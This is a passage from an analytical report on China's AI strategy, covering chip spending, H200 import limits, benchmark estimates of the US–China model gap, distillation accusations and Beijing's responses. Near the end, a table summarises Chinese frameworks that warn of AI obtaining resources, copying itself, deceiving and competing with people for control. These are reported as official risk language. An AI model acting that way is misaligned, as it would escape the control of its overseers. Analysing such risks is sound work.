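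A shortage of money could also keep a country in second place, and Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. Alibaba said it spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud equipment in the year to September 2025. Tencent's capital spending for 2025 was just under 80 billion yuan, and the Financial Times put ByteDance's at about 150 billion. Together, the three figures come to roughly $49 billion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion in the same year.

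Most of the money in the state's programmes goes to other things or is spread over many years, so they may close less of this gap than their size suggests.

| Source | Total | Average per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, 2025 | $49 billion | $49 billion | Data centres and equipment, for cloud customers as well as models |
| Four large American companies, 2025 | About $400 billion | About $400 billion | The same |
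| Bank of China programme, from 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | $28 billion | Chips, robots, biomanufacturing and materials as well as models |
| National AI fund, set up in 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Not published | Shares in AI companies |
| State chip fund, third round, 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Not published | Chip factories, machines and materials |
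| State-guided funds in AI companies, 2000–2023 | $184 billion | $8 billion | Shares in 9,623 companies |

The economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman arrived at the $184 billion estimate by tracing more than 20,000 investments by government venture funds. The total averages about $19 million per company and covers 24 years, the great majority of them before ChatGPT, when an AI start-up was more likely to sell face recognition than a language model. It was not a budget for building AGI, though it is sometimes quoted as one.

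The Bank of China's trillion yuan is also easy to misread, because banks mostly lend. Loans suit a robot factory, which can offer its machines as security, much better than a lab with no revenue and an unproven idea.

Nobody publishes the share of Chinese state money that reaches frontier models, but the known cases suggest it is small. The national AI fund's 1 billion yuan for DeepSeek was less than 2 percent of the fund's capital. The state chip fund is nearly six times as large as the AI fund. Beijing spends heavily on chips, where it thinks foreigners can cut China off, and leaves the models mainly to companies.

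Chinese private investors are also more cautious than American ones. *US vs China*, a website that credits its figures to Stanford University's AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. *US vs China* does not specify whether these totals include the state-guided funds, and the totals are a poor guide to what companies like Tencent spend on AI out of their own profits.

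The shortage of money is tied to the shortage of chips. American companies spend most of their AI budgets on chips and the buildings around them, and Tencent spent less than it planned because it couldn't get the chips. But the chip shortage isn't the only reason Tencent didn't spend more. In 2024 it spent HK$112 billion ($14 billion) on buying back its own shares, more than its entire capital spending that year, even though it could legally rent as many advanced chips abroad as it could find. Its managers evidently didn't think AI was worth all the money they could raise. ByteDance apparently disagreed, since it spent about twice as much as Tencent in 2025.

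### The H200 chips in Hong Kong

Beijing has restricted imports of the H200, which we would not expect if it badly wanted more computing power. Some Chinese companies welcomed the chip, but Chinese customs officers blocked the first shipments in January 2026, and in July American officials still described the exports as minimal. That month The Information reported that Chinese officials would let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy limited quantities, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total.

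Sales picked up after that. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200 and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. Several Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, according to CNA, but about 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company had just lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the loudest advocate for selling to China.

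The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory, so the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds the computing power of everything Huawei will produce in 2026. They would fill seven data centres the size of Horinger and add perhaps 30 percent to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* had calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

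The figure of 600,000 is uncertain because it comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, which is probably too low, that many chips would be worth $12 billion, five times the sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Perhaps Nvidia had sold many of them earlier, or hadn't yet been paid. But the general account has support from Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, who also said that China had largely refused to accept delivery, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

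For most of 2026, Washington was willing to sell and Chinese companies were willing to buy, but the Chinese government obstructed the sales. A strict version of the view that China is forced into second place can't explain this.

Still, refusing the chips may have hurt Chinese labs less than it seems. Until November they could rent Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. These chips are a generation newer than the H200 and much better for training. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule on rentals might reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. That estimate covers everything the rule affects, but it suggests the trade through third countries was several times larger than the licensed sales. Beijing could protect its chip industry at home while letting its best labs train their models in Malaysia.

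Under the July approvals, officials reportedly wanted companies to use the imported chips only for training and to run their finished models on Chinese processors. A government interested only in spreading AI through the economy would have little reason to require this, because factories and hospitals benefit from AI when models are run. Those terms gave model developers the foreign hardware they needed most and reserved the larger, easier market for Huawei. The restriction may also have been a simple technical judgement, since Chinese chips are already adequate for running many models but still poor at training them.

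### Domestic chips and scattered data centres

China had refused other foreign chips before the H200. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China, and the internet regulator reportedly told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to cancel orders for one of Nvidia's graphics cards. That November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed.

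It seems that the rule has exceptions or that some people ignore it. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that Nvidia's B300, one of its best chips, was recently found in a data centre used by the state-owned company China Telecom.

Requiring Chinese labs to use domestic chips slows them down now in the hope of helping them later. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as buggy and badly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. Nvidia's software became good partly because demanding customers kept finding faults in it. If the best Chinese labs keep using Nvidia, Huawei won't get that feedback. RAND describes this as a choice between near-term progress in models and longer-term resilience to sanctions.

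Huawei is already selling nearly every chip it can make, because memory limits its output, so importing 600,000 H200s would have left few, if any, Ascend chips unsold in 2026. But officials may be thinking about 2028, when Chinese memory production should be much higher. Investors will also hesitate to pay for new chip factories if they think Beijing will let Nvidia back in.

China has also spread its chips over a very large number of sites. In 2023 it had 14 national supercomputing centres, 60 "intelligent computing" centres for AI and 633 large data centres, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Spreading chips out makes training harder, because chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, and even inside a single site they spend part of their time waiting for it. A hundred centres with a thousand chips each can serve a lot of chatbot users, but they can't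 easily train a model the way one centre with a hundred thousand chips could.

The simpler explanation for the scattered chips is that every province wanted a computing centre, not that Beijing prefers diffusion to frontier models. Xi complained about this kind of copying in 2025, and RAND lists the allocation of chips among the wasteful parts of Chinese policy. If Beijing had scattered the chips on purpose, it would be strange for the government to then build a national network to pool them.

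Horinger is a sign that this may be slowly changing. A building that Epoch AI expects to open there in early 2028 can reportedly hold 100,000 Huawei chips. But Epoch AI also uses a reported figure that about 76 percent of the area's server racks are in use, so even there roughly a quarter are unused. It isn't clear whether the operators lack chips or customers.

### Why Beijing would turn down compute

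One explanation for the H200 decision is that China's leaders don't think AGI is close. A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within two or three years would have taken the chips and worried about Huawei later. This also fits the official texts, which set no date for AGI.

Self-reliance explains more of the details, including the domestic-chip rules, the size of the chip fund and the decision to allow some imports for training. It also looks more reasonable after November 2026, when an American company stopped shipping. But fear of being cut off is normally a reason to stockpile. Chinese companies stockpiled foreign memory before the controls of December 2024, and Beijing could have brought 600,000 H200s across the border from Hong Kong while they were still on offer. Beijing must have thought that protecting the market for Chinese chips mattered more than the extra computing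 power. Self-reliance therefore works as an explanation only if Beijing also felt little urgency, at least about the next year or two.

When customs officers blocked the H200 in January, Beijing may have been trying to get better terms by seeming reluctant, such as permission to buy Blackwell chips. TIME quoted the view that China had "a lot of incentive to look like it might be blocking" chips. China's leaders do care about the controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that China "needs to stop this spiral" of new controls, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, a report on the Trump-Xi summit that November. The commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures earlier that week. But if the refusal was a negotiating tactic, it had gone badly by late November. China had no Blackwell licences, had lost its supply of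 new H200s and faced a ban on renting.

Poor coordination is the best explanation for the scattered data centres and perhaps for some of the delays over the H200. The industry ministry and the state planning commission both have a say in chip policy, and customs officers and the internet regulator have enforced it. Companies received different signals from one month to the next. Poor coordination is a less convincing explanation for a stockpile of 600,000 chips that everyone involved knew about.

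These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low urgency about AGI | Beijing leaves the chips in Hong Kong even as labs lose their rented capacity | Emergency imports for one or two leading labs |
| Long-term self-reliance | Import limits get tighter as Huawei's output rises, and stay looser for training | Beijing approves large imports for running models while Chinese chips go unsold |
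| Bargaining | Large imports soon after an American concession | Beijing refuses better chips when Washington offers them |
| Poor coordination | Agencies give conflicting orders, and chips stay idle despite efforts to pool them | Beijing quickly moves scarce chips to a few sites once it decides to |

If officials wrote down why they limited the H200, their internal instructions would be more useful than any inference from customs data. Some of those instructions may leak, as details of DeepSeek's investor meeting apparently did.

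The evidence so far suggests that second place is mostly forced on China's leading labs but is partly a result of Beijing's own choices. The labs buy and rent chips, apparently sometimes use smuggled ones, and would almost certainly train larger models if they had more. Beijing faces the same chip shortage but has chosen to make it somewhat worse for now, mainly to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. This policy is a poor way to reach AGI before the United States in the next few years, but quite a sensible way to try to lead in the 2030s. It would also suit a government that was content to stay close behind until then.

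The November rule makes Beijing's next decision easier to interpret. As long as Chinese labs could rent better chips abroad, keeping H200s out of China did them little harm. Many labs will now lose that option, and the chips in Hong Kong may be the best they can legally get. If Beijing lets most of those chips in for training, it probably cares more about staying near the frontier than its earlier refusals suggested. If they are still in Hong Kong in mid-2027, it will be hard to argue that Beijing is in a hurry.

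## How far behind Chinese models are, and how they follow

DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, and by July three testers had produced different estimates of how far it trailed the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of five months on a set of hacking tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated about eight months. All three figures could be correct, because the estimate depends on the tests used and how the tester converts scores into months.

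### From test scores to months

Testers estimate how far Chinese models are behind by giving many models the same tasks, combining each model's results into one score, and checking when an American model first reached a Chinese model's current score. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025. About eight and a half months later, on 20 April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, higher than GPT-5. The American model just above Kimi K2.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. Measured from that date, Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind.

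In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 explains that this problem arises because scores rise in steps as models come out. Comparing a trailing model with the American model scoring just below it overstates the gap, while using the one just above understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through the scores. A rough version of that method uses Epoch AI's finding that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024.

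| Method | American model used | Lag of Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Count from an earlier leader that it beat | GPT-5 (150.0) | 8.5 months |
| Count from the first model clearly ahead of it | Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | 5 months |
| Divide the difference in scores by 14 points a year | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7), the leader that day | 5 months |

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the last method would then have given between six and seven months.

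Epoch AI measures the gap by taking the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 and counting back to the last day when the best American model was no more than one point ahead. The gap averages seven months in data through December 2025. It has ranged from four months to 14, with the longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The measured gap grows by a day every day until a new Chinese model arrives, and then drops suddenly. Estimates made a few weeks apart can therefore be quite different solely because of when models were released.

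The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, a spread equal to about nine months of progress at the usual rate. The average lag across many models is more reliable than the lag of any single one.

Epoch AI has a more recent figure for open-weight models, which have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese and American models, since almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The gap sounds much larger when measured in points. It averaged eight points, which Epoch AI likens to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released more than eight months apart.

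### Why the estimates differ

CAISI's method resembles the marking of a school exam. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as a question with a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then converts the abilities into a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap means GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

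The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of translating programs from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On abstract puzzles that are also mostly secret, the scores were 46 and 79.

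Developers can tune a model to public tests, or train on the questions by accident because they are widely available online. That may explain some of the difference, but V4 Pro also did badly on CAISI's set of hacking challenges, which is public. The science questions may now be too easy to separate good models from the best. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish, so CAISI's figure is more reliable. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to be ahead, but it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that it ran the model properly.

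Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and said its coding ability fell between that of two recent versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI tested the model in July. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8.

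China's apparent two-month gain on America since the spring may be partly due to a change of tests. The July tests left out the abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done so badly. On seven of the eight tests that CAISI reported for both models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other.

The British estimate covers only cyber skills. UK AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and also had them attack simulated company networks without human help. GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months earlier on the short tasks, and got about as far on the simulated networks as one released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

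Most open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in UK AISI's internal tests, so the gap on cyber skills seems to have narrowed. UK AISI warns that readers can't conclude from this result how open models compare on other abilities, or whether they will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

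| Tester and date | Models compared | What they did | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American | Many kinds of test | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | Many kinds of test | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | Nine tests in five fields | About 8 months |
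| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the American frontier | Nine tests in four fields | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and the American frontier | Cyber tests only | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best closed models | Cyber tests only | 4 to 7 months |

All these figures are based on release dates, so they leave out models that companies have built but not released. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview, for example, scored 80 percent on PortBench, almost twice GLM-5.2's score. If American companies hold back their best models longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is larger than the public one. An American company that delays a release for safety reasons will also make China appear to catch up.

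A gap measured in percentages is even easier to misread than one measured in months, because on a test where every good model scores above 90 percent, a difference of a few points can represent half a year of work. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models and described it as near parity.

### Kimi K3 in the rankings

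Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking between July and mid-September 2026 because newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI passed it, according to The Korea Times. The model itself didn't get worse. Some of those companies have several models on the list, so ninth place doesn't necessarily mean that eight companies were ahead of Moonshot. Kimi K3's place also depends on the ranking used. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) noted in mid-August that it was in the top three on the Vals Index.

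The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together a week after its release and found a much wider gap in cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, models had to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

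These results are preliminary and do not measure the lag in months. But Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had come out only a month before. So within the same few weeks, a Chinese model was third in the world but far behind on dangerous cyber skills, and Chinese models were improving quickly.

### What distillation can transfer

A developer distils a strong model by asking it many questions and training another model to produce similar answers. The second model learns from worked solutions that the first developer's spending made possible. The method is common and usually legitimate, since companies often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

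In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a small existing Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its own R1 model. The trained model scored 73 percent on a well-known American mathematics exam. When DeepSeek instead had the same Qwen model learn by trial and error, which was more expensive, it scored only 47 percent.

Distillation works less well for abilities that the questions don't cover. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human judges were impressed. More careful tests showed that the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's confident style and improved little on tasks that were rare in the training examples. A student model also can't learn from answers that the teacher refuses to give. American developers try to stop their models from helping with cyberattacks, and The Decoder suggests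 that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse in that area.

A student model trained this way doesn't normally overtake its teacher, either. DeepSeek's researchers concluded in the same 2025 work that distillation was economical, but that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more trial-and-error training. Distillation also doesn't give a lab the teacher's parameters, the chips that trained it or the experience of building it. But a lab that combines distillation with its own inventions can surpass the teacher in some areas.

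### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. OpenAI's terms of service forbid this kind of use, as Yusuf Mahmood pointed out in written testimony to the committee that April.

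The White House made a similar accusation the same month. In a memo reported by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

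In a joint warning on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Anthropic separately accused DeepSeek and Moonshot that month of passing some of their users' requests to Claude, which would mean customers sometimes got Claude's answers under another name.

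Beijing replied that many AI companies use distillation, told Washington to stop making "unfounded accusations", and accused it of seeking a monopoly. Many companies do use distillation, but the charge is about unauthorised access. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that the allegations were still contested.

The evidence that some distillation took place is fairly good. OpenAI and Anthropic can see who uses their models, two competitors made similar complaints, and three government agencies later agreed with them. But both companies would benefit if Washington restricted their Chinese rivals, and the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' records. Outsiders can't check the figures, and the links between account holders and particular labs are the hardest part to verify.

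There is less support for the agencies' claim, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The amount of data can't settle this, as a rough calculation shows. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. That is far too few to have taught a model most of what it knows. But 16 million is also 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to improve the small Qwen model so much, although Anthropic's figure covers three companies. The exchanges could therefore have made a large difference in the last stages of training, where models learn to reason and use tools.

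The agencies' claim about Beijing is weaker still. According to CyberScoop, they take the scale of the campaigns since 2024 as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy. But competing companies could copy on a large scale without any instruction from the state. The accusation in the advisory's title, as the NSA gives it, is against companies, not the government. And "awareness" doesn't imply direction, since a government can know that its companies copy foreign models and leave them alone because the copying is useful, without having planned it.

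### Advantages that Americans overestimate

Many Americans believe China is about to catch up, regardless of what the tests show. Qian thinks this belief is more psychological than technical. She traces it partly to the shock of DeepSeek's success in January 2025, after which people began to suspect that China had a hidden advantage that tests don't capture. She argues that they also mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the general picture.

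Talent is one of her examples. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, though American commentators notice when prominent researchers return to China, as Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and Tencent's Yao Shunyu did. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American labs, and at the end of 2025 DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. These figures are good evidence against a general exodus, but they don't cover people who trained in China and never left, who could matter more to Chinese labs.

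Qian argues that Chinese and American labs start from much the same, mostly Western, data, despite China's huge population and extensive surveillance. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of the text on the web, and companies such as Tencent don't let competitors collect what people write on their platforms. Improvements increasingly come from later training on specialised examples and exercises. Qian cites an estimate that this later stage took about 5 percent of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic used in early 2024, and will take 55 percent by late 2026. China's industry for producing such data is young, and its labs still buy some of it. This may be another reason American models' answers are so attractive to them.

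Qian wants the United States to be able to slow down, and her argument supports that. Her argument also helps in judging China's intent. A government plan to lead the world in AI is evidence that officials want to lead, and Americans who treat it as evidence that China is leading will misjudge both its intent and its position. The opposite mistake is to see through the exaggerated claims, conclude that China is well behind, and assume without further evidence that it is content to be there.

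### Inferring intent from the gap

If Chinese labs stay seven months behind a frontier that advances 14 points a year, they must also be improving by about 14 points a year. They have done this with far fewer chips, so a steady gap isn't a sign that they are holding back.

Probably no one is choosing the size of the gap. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model so far when CAISI (2025) tested it in November 2025, and CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were competing at that level. In the summer of 2026, Z.ai and Moonshot each produced the strongest open model at the time, within five weeks of each other. If the companies were choosing second place, each would have to stop just short of the American leaders while trying its hardest to beat its Chinese rivals. Beijing could slow all of them at once by limiting their chips, but it couldn't control the size of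 the gap to within a few months.

Copying can produce a steady gap that no one intends. A lab can't train on an American model's answers until it has access to the model, and then it needs time to collect examples, train and test. A company that relied mostly on this method, called distillation, would usually be a few months behind, even if it wanted to be first.

A shortage of chips would also keep labs behind, but the gap hasn't simply followed American chip policy. The gap was 14 months in the spring of 2024 and has been shorter ever since, even though the US tightened its chip controls that December. This is only modest evidence that chips aren't the whole explanation, because some of the early gap came from OpenAI's head start and Chinese labs could still rent chips abroad.

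Distillation is compatible with either goal. A company content to follow will copy because it is cheap, but one that wants to lead and lacks chips will also copy, then use the computing power it saves on its own ideas. DeepSeek's work on new model designs and Z.ai's plans for self-improving AI look more like attempts to lead, though neither has put a Chinese model in the lead.

Low prices don't show which of the two goals China is pursuing either. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out five months later. One would expect that gap from a deliberate follower, but part of it comes from comparing DeepSeek with an older American flagship. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, and found that V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

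Chinese labs' dependence on American models' answers will be easier to judge if the labs lose access to them. Mythos Preview offers a partial test, because Anthropic restricted it from the start and Chinese labs presumably had little chance to query it. It appeared in April 2026, so at the usual lag of four to eight months, a Chinese model would match its cyber skills between August and December. A match in that period would suggest that Chinese labs can follow without much copying, although they might have learned from GPT-5.5, which was easier to access. A much longer delay would support the American agencies' view of distillation, but a lack of chips could cause the same delay.

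## Whether Beijing thinks arriving first decides the contest

Second place is much worse for China if the first country to build self-improving AI gains a lasting advantage. If leads fade within months, as Graylin thinks, China loses little by finishing a close second. No official text endorses second place or sets a goal of reaching AGI first, so Beijing's beliefs about superintelligence are some of the best remaining evidence of its strategy.

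A lead of the same length can matter more if AI progress speeds up. At the recent rate, a seven-month gap equals about eight points on Epoch AI's index. If self-improving AI made progress ten times as fast, the same gap would equal about 80 points. A follower that kept up would still reach each level seven months after the leader, but the leader could use those months to attack it, for example by breaking into its networks or disabling its weapons.

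A government that thinks arriving first decides the contest has to believe that AI could improve very suddenly, that its builders would stay in control of it, and that they could use their head start to shut everyone else out. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the American version of this belief in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. He also wrote that China could compete "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", so he evidently thought it hadn't yet.

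Americans disagree about this too. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the case against selling advanced chips to China depends on superintelligence being close, and that progress seemed to have plateaued. But the frontier kept advancing in 2026 at about its earlier rate. The paper's first point still applies equally to Beijing, which has less reason to turn down foreign chips if it thinks superintelligence is near.

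### The reaction to Mythos

When Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Beijing saw a foreign model that could find weaknesses in Chinese systems before any Chinese model could. Mint reports that Beijing was alarmed and pressed Chinese companies to catch up. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June Tang Jie of Z.ai told Elon Musk on X that China would have a comparable model before the end of the year. In August Z.ai announced that it had matched Mythos.

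That would be a lag of about four months, at the short end of the usual range. But the claim comes from Z.ai, whose earlier comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude looked generous compared with CAISI's results. Even Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was far behind on hacking, so Z.ai would have had to improve very quickly to match Mythos a month later.

Beijing's reaction is more informative than Z.ai's claim. A government that cared only about factories and exports would have little reason to press companies to match a hacking model. Defenders of the "different contest" reading could argue that Beijing made an exception for security. That is plausible, because Jeffrey Ding's theory about how technology spreads was never meant to cover cyberattacks. Pressure to match Mythos also fits a deliberate follower at least as well as a racer, since a follower has to stay close.

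The alarm also had limits. Mythos may have been one reason officials agreed in July to let in a few of Nvidia's H200 chips for training, but they kept most out. If China's leaders had concluded that the next such model would decide the contest, they would probably have worried less about protecting Huawei's sales.

Beijing's handling of a Chinese equivalent of Mythos could reveal more about whether it thinks arriving first decides the contest. ChinaTalk imagines three possibilities: the developer publishes the model as usual, officials give it first to ministries and trusted companies, or the state keeps it secret. Secrecy would suggest that officials saw the model as a weapon whose value depended on others not having it. Beijing's draft export controls point towards closer supervision of the best models, but not secrecy.

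### The call to slow down

On 12 September Amodei proposed a coordinated global slowdown in frontier AI development and acknowledged that it would need China's cooperation. He also wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over authoritarian governments, and supported continued limits on sales of chips and chip-making machines to China. From Beijing's point of view, he was asking China to stop catching up while the United States kept its advantage.

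Two days later a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" and a Cold War tactic for holding back a rival, Mint reports. The ministry warned that fear, confrontation and unfair competition would disrupt global AI governance, according to Enikos, a Greek news site relaying a Guardian article. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Guardian that Beijing saw the calls as an attempt to lock in the American advantage. He said Beijing regarded AI as a core capability for national sovereignty and was not open to a slowdown on American companies' terms.

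The refusal does little to show which of the four readings is right. A government trying to lead would refuse because it couldn't overtake the Americans during a pause. One content to follow would also refuse if it feared that a pause would freeze the gap, or that the Americans would use their extra chips to widen it afterwards. If China is second because it lacks chips, its first objection would be to the chip controls. A government interested mainly in adoption could accept a pause at the frontier more easily, since its factories could keep installing existing models, but it would also object to losing chips.

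The foreign ministry's statement makes more sense as an attack on the chip controls in Amodei's proposal than as an objection to an American slowdown. The controls would hurt China under any of the four readings, whereas a China intent on overtaking would have gained if the Americans had slowed down by themselves, and might have done better to say nothing. Trump did assume that China would be pleased. On the day the ministry spoke, he posted that a "SICK conspiracy" was under way against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

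#### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security and head of China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an essay on AI on 13 September. Amodei's essay had appeared the day before, so Chen had probably written most of his before he knew of the proposal. Mint reports that he called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and presented it as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States.

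Chen clearly cares who wins, but the phrase about a technological revolution suggests a long contest. Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a government research institute on information technology, used much the same language in the Party journal Qiushi in May, citing Xi. The industrial revolutions that Chinese officials have in mind lasted for decades. A country could join one a few months late and still do very well, but missing one altogether could make it suffer for a century, as many Chinese people think China did. Officials who think in these terms can treat AI as vital without believing that the first country to reach a particular level wins everything.

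Chen's list of dangers also suggests that he doesn't believe in superintelligence. According to Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, Chen doesn't mention human extinction. He puts threats to social stability first, such as deepfakes and foreign influence campaigns, followed by cyberattacks that harvest sensitive and personal data. Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, adds that he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. If Chen expected superintelligence to give a rival permanent superiority, he would have good reason, as security minister, to put that near the top, although he might not do so in public.

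Chen's fears center on what people might do with AI, partly because his ministry deals with spies, subversion and foreign governments. Dealing with the possibility that AI itself might act against everyone is more the internet regulator's job.

### Loss of control in official language

The Cyberspace Administration's warnings about loss of control have become more specific since 2024. It has overseen three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, which identifies risks and suggests ways to deal with them. It also helped issue separate guidelines for AI agents.

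| Date | Document | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First framework | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control |
| September 2025 | Second framework | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control became a governing principle |
| May 2026 | Joint guidelines on AI agents | Developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from bad behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say |
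| September 2026 | Third framework | More on deception, agents, cyber threats from stronger models, and AI that might one day improve itself |

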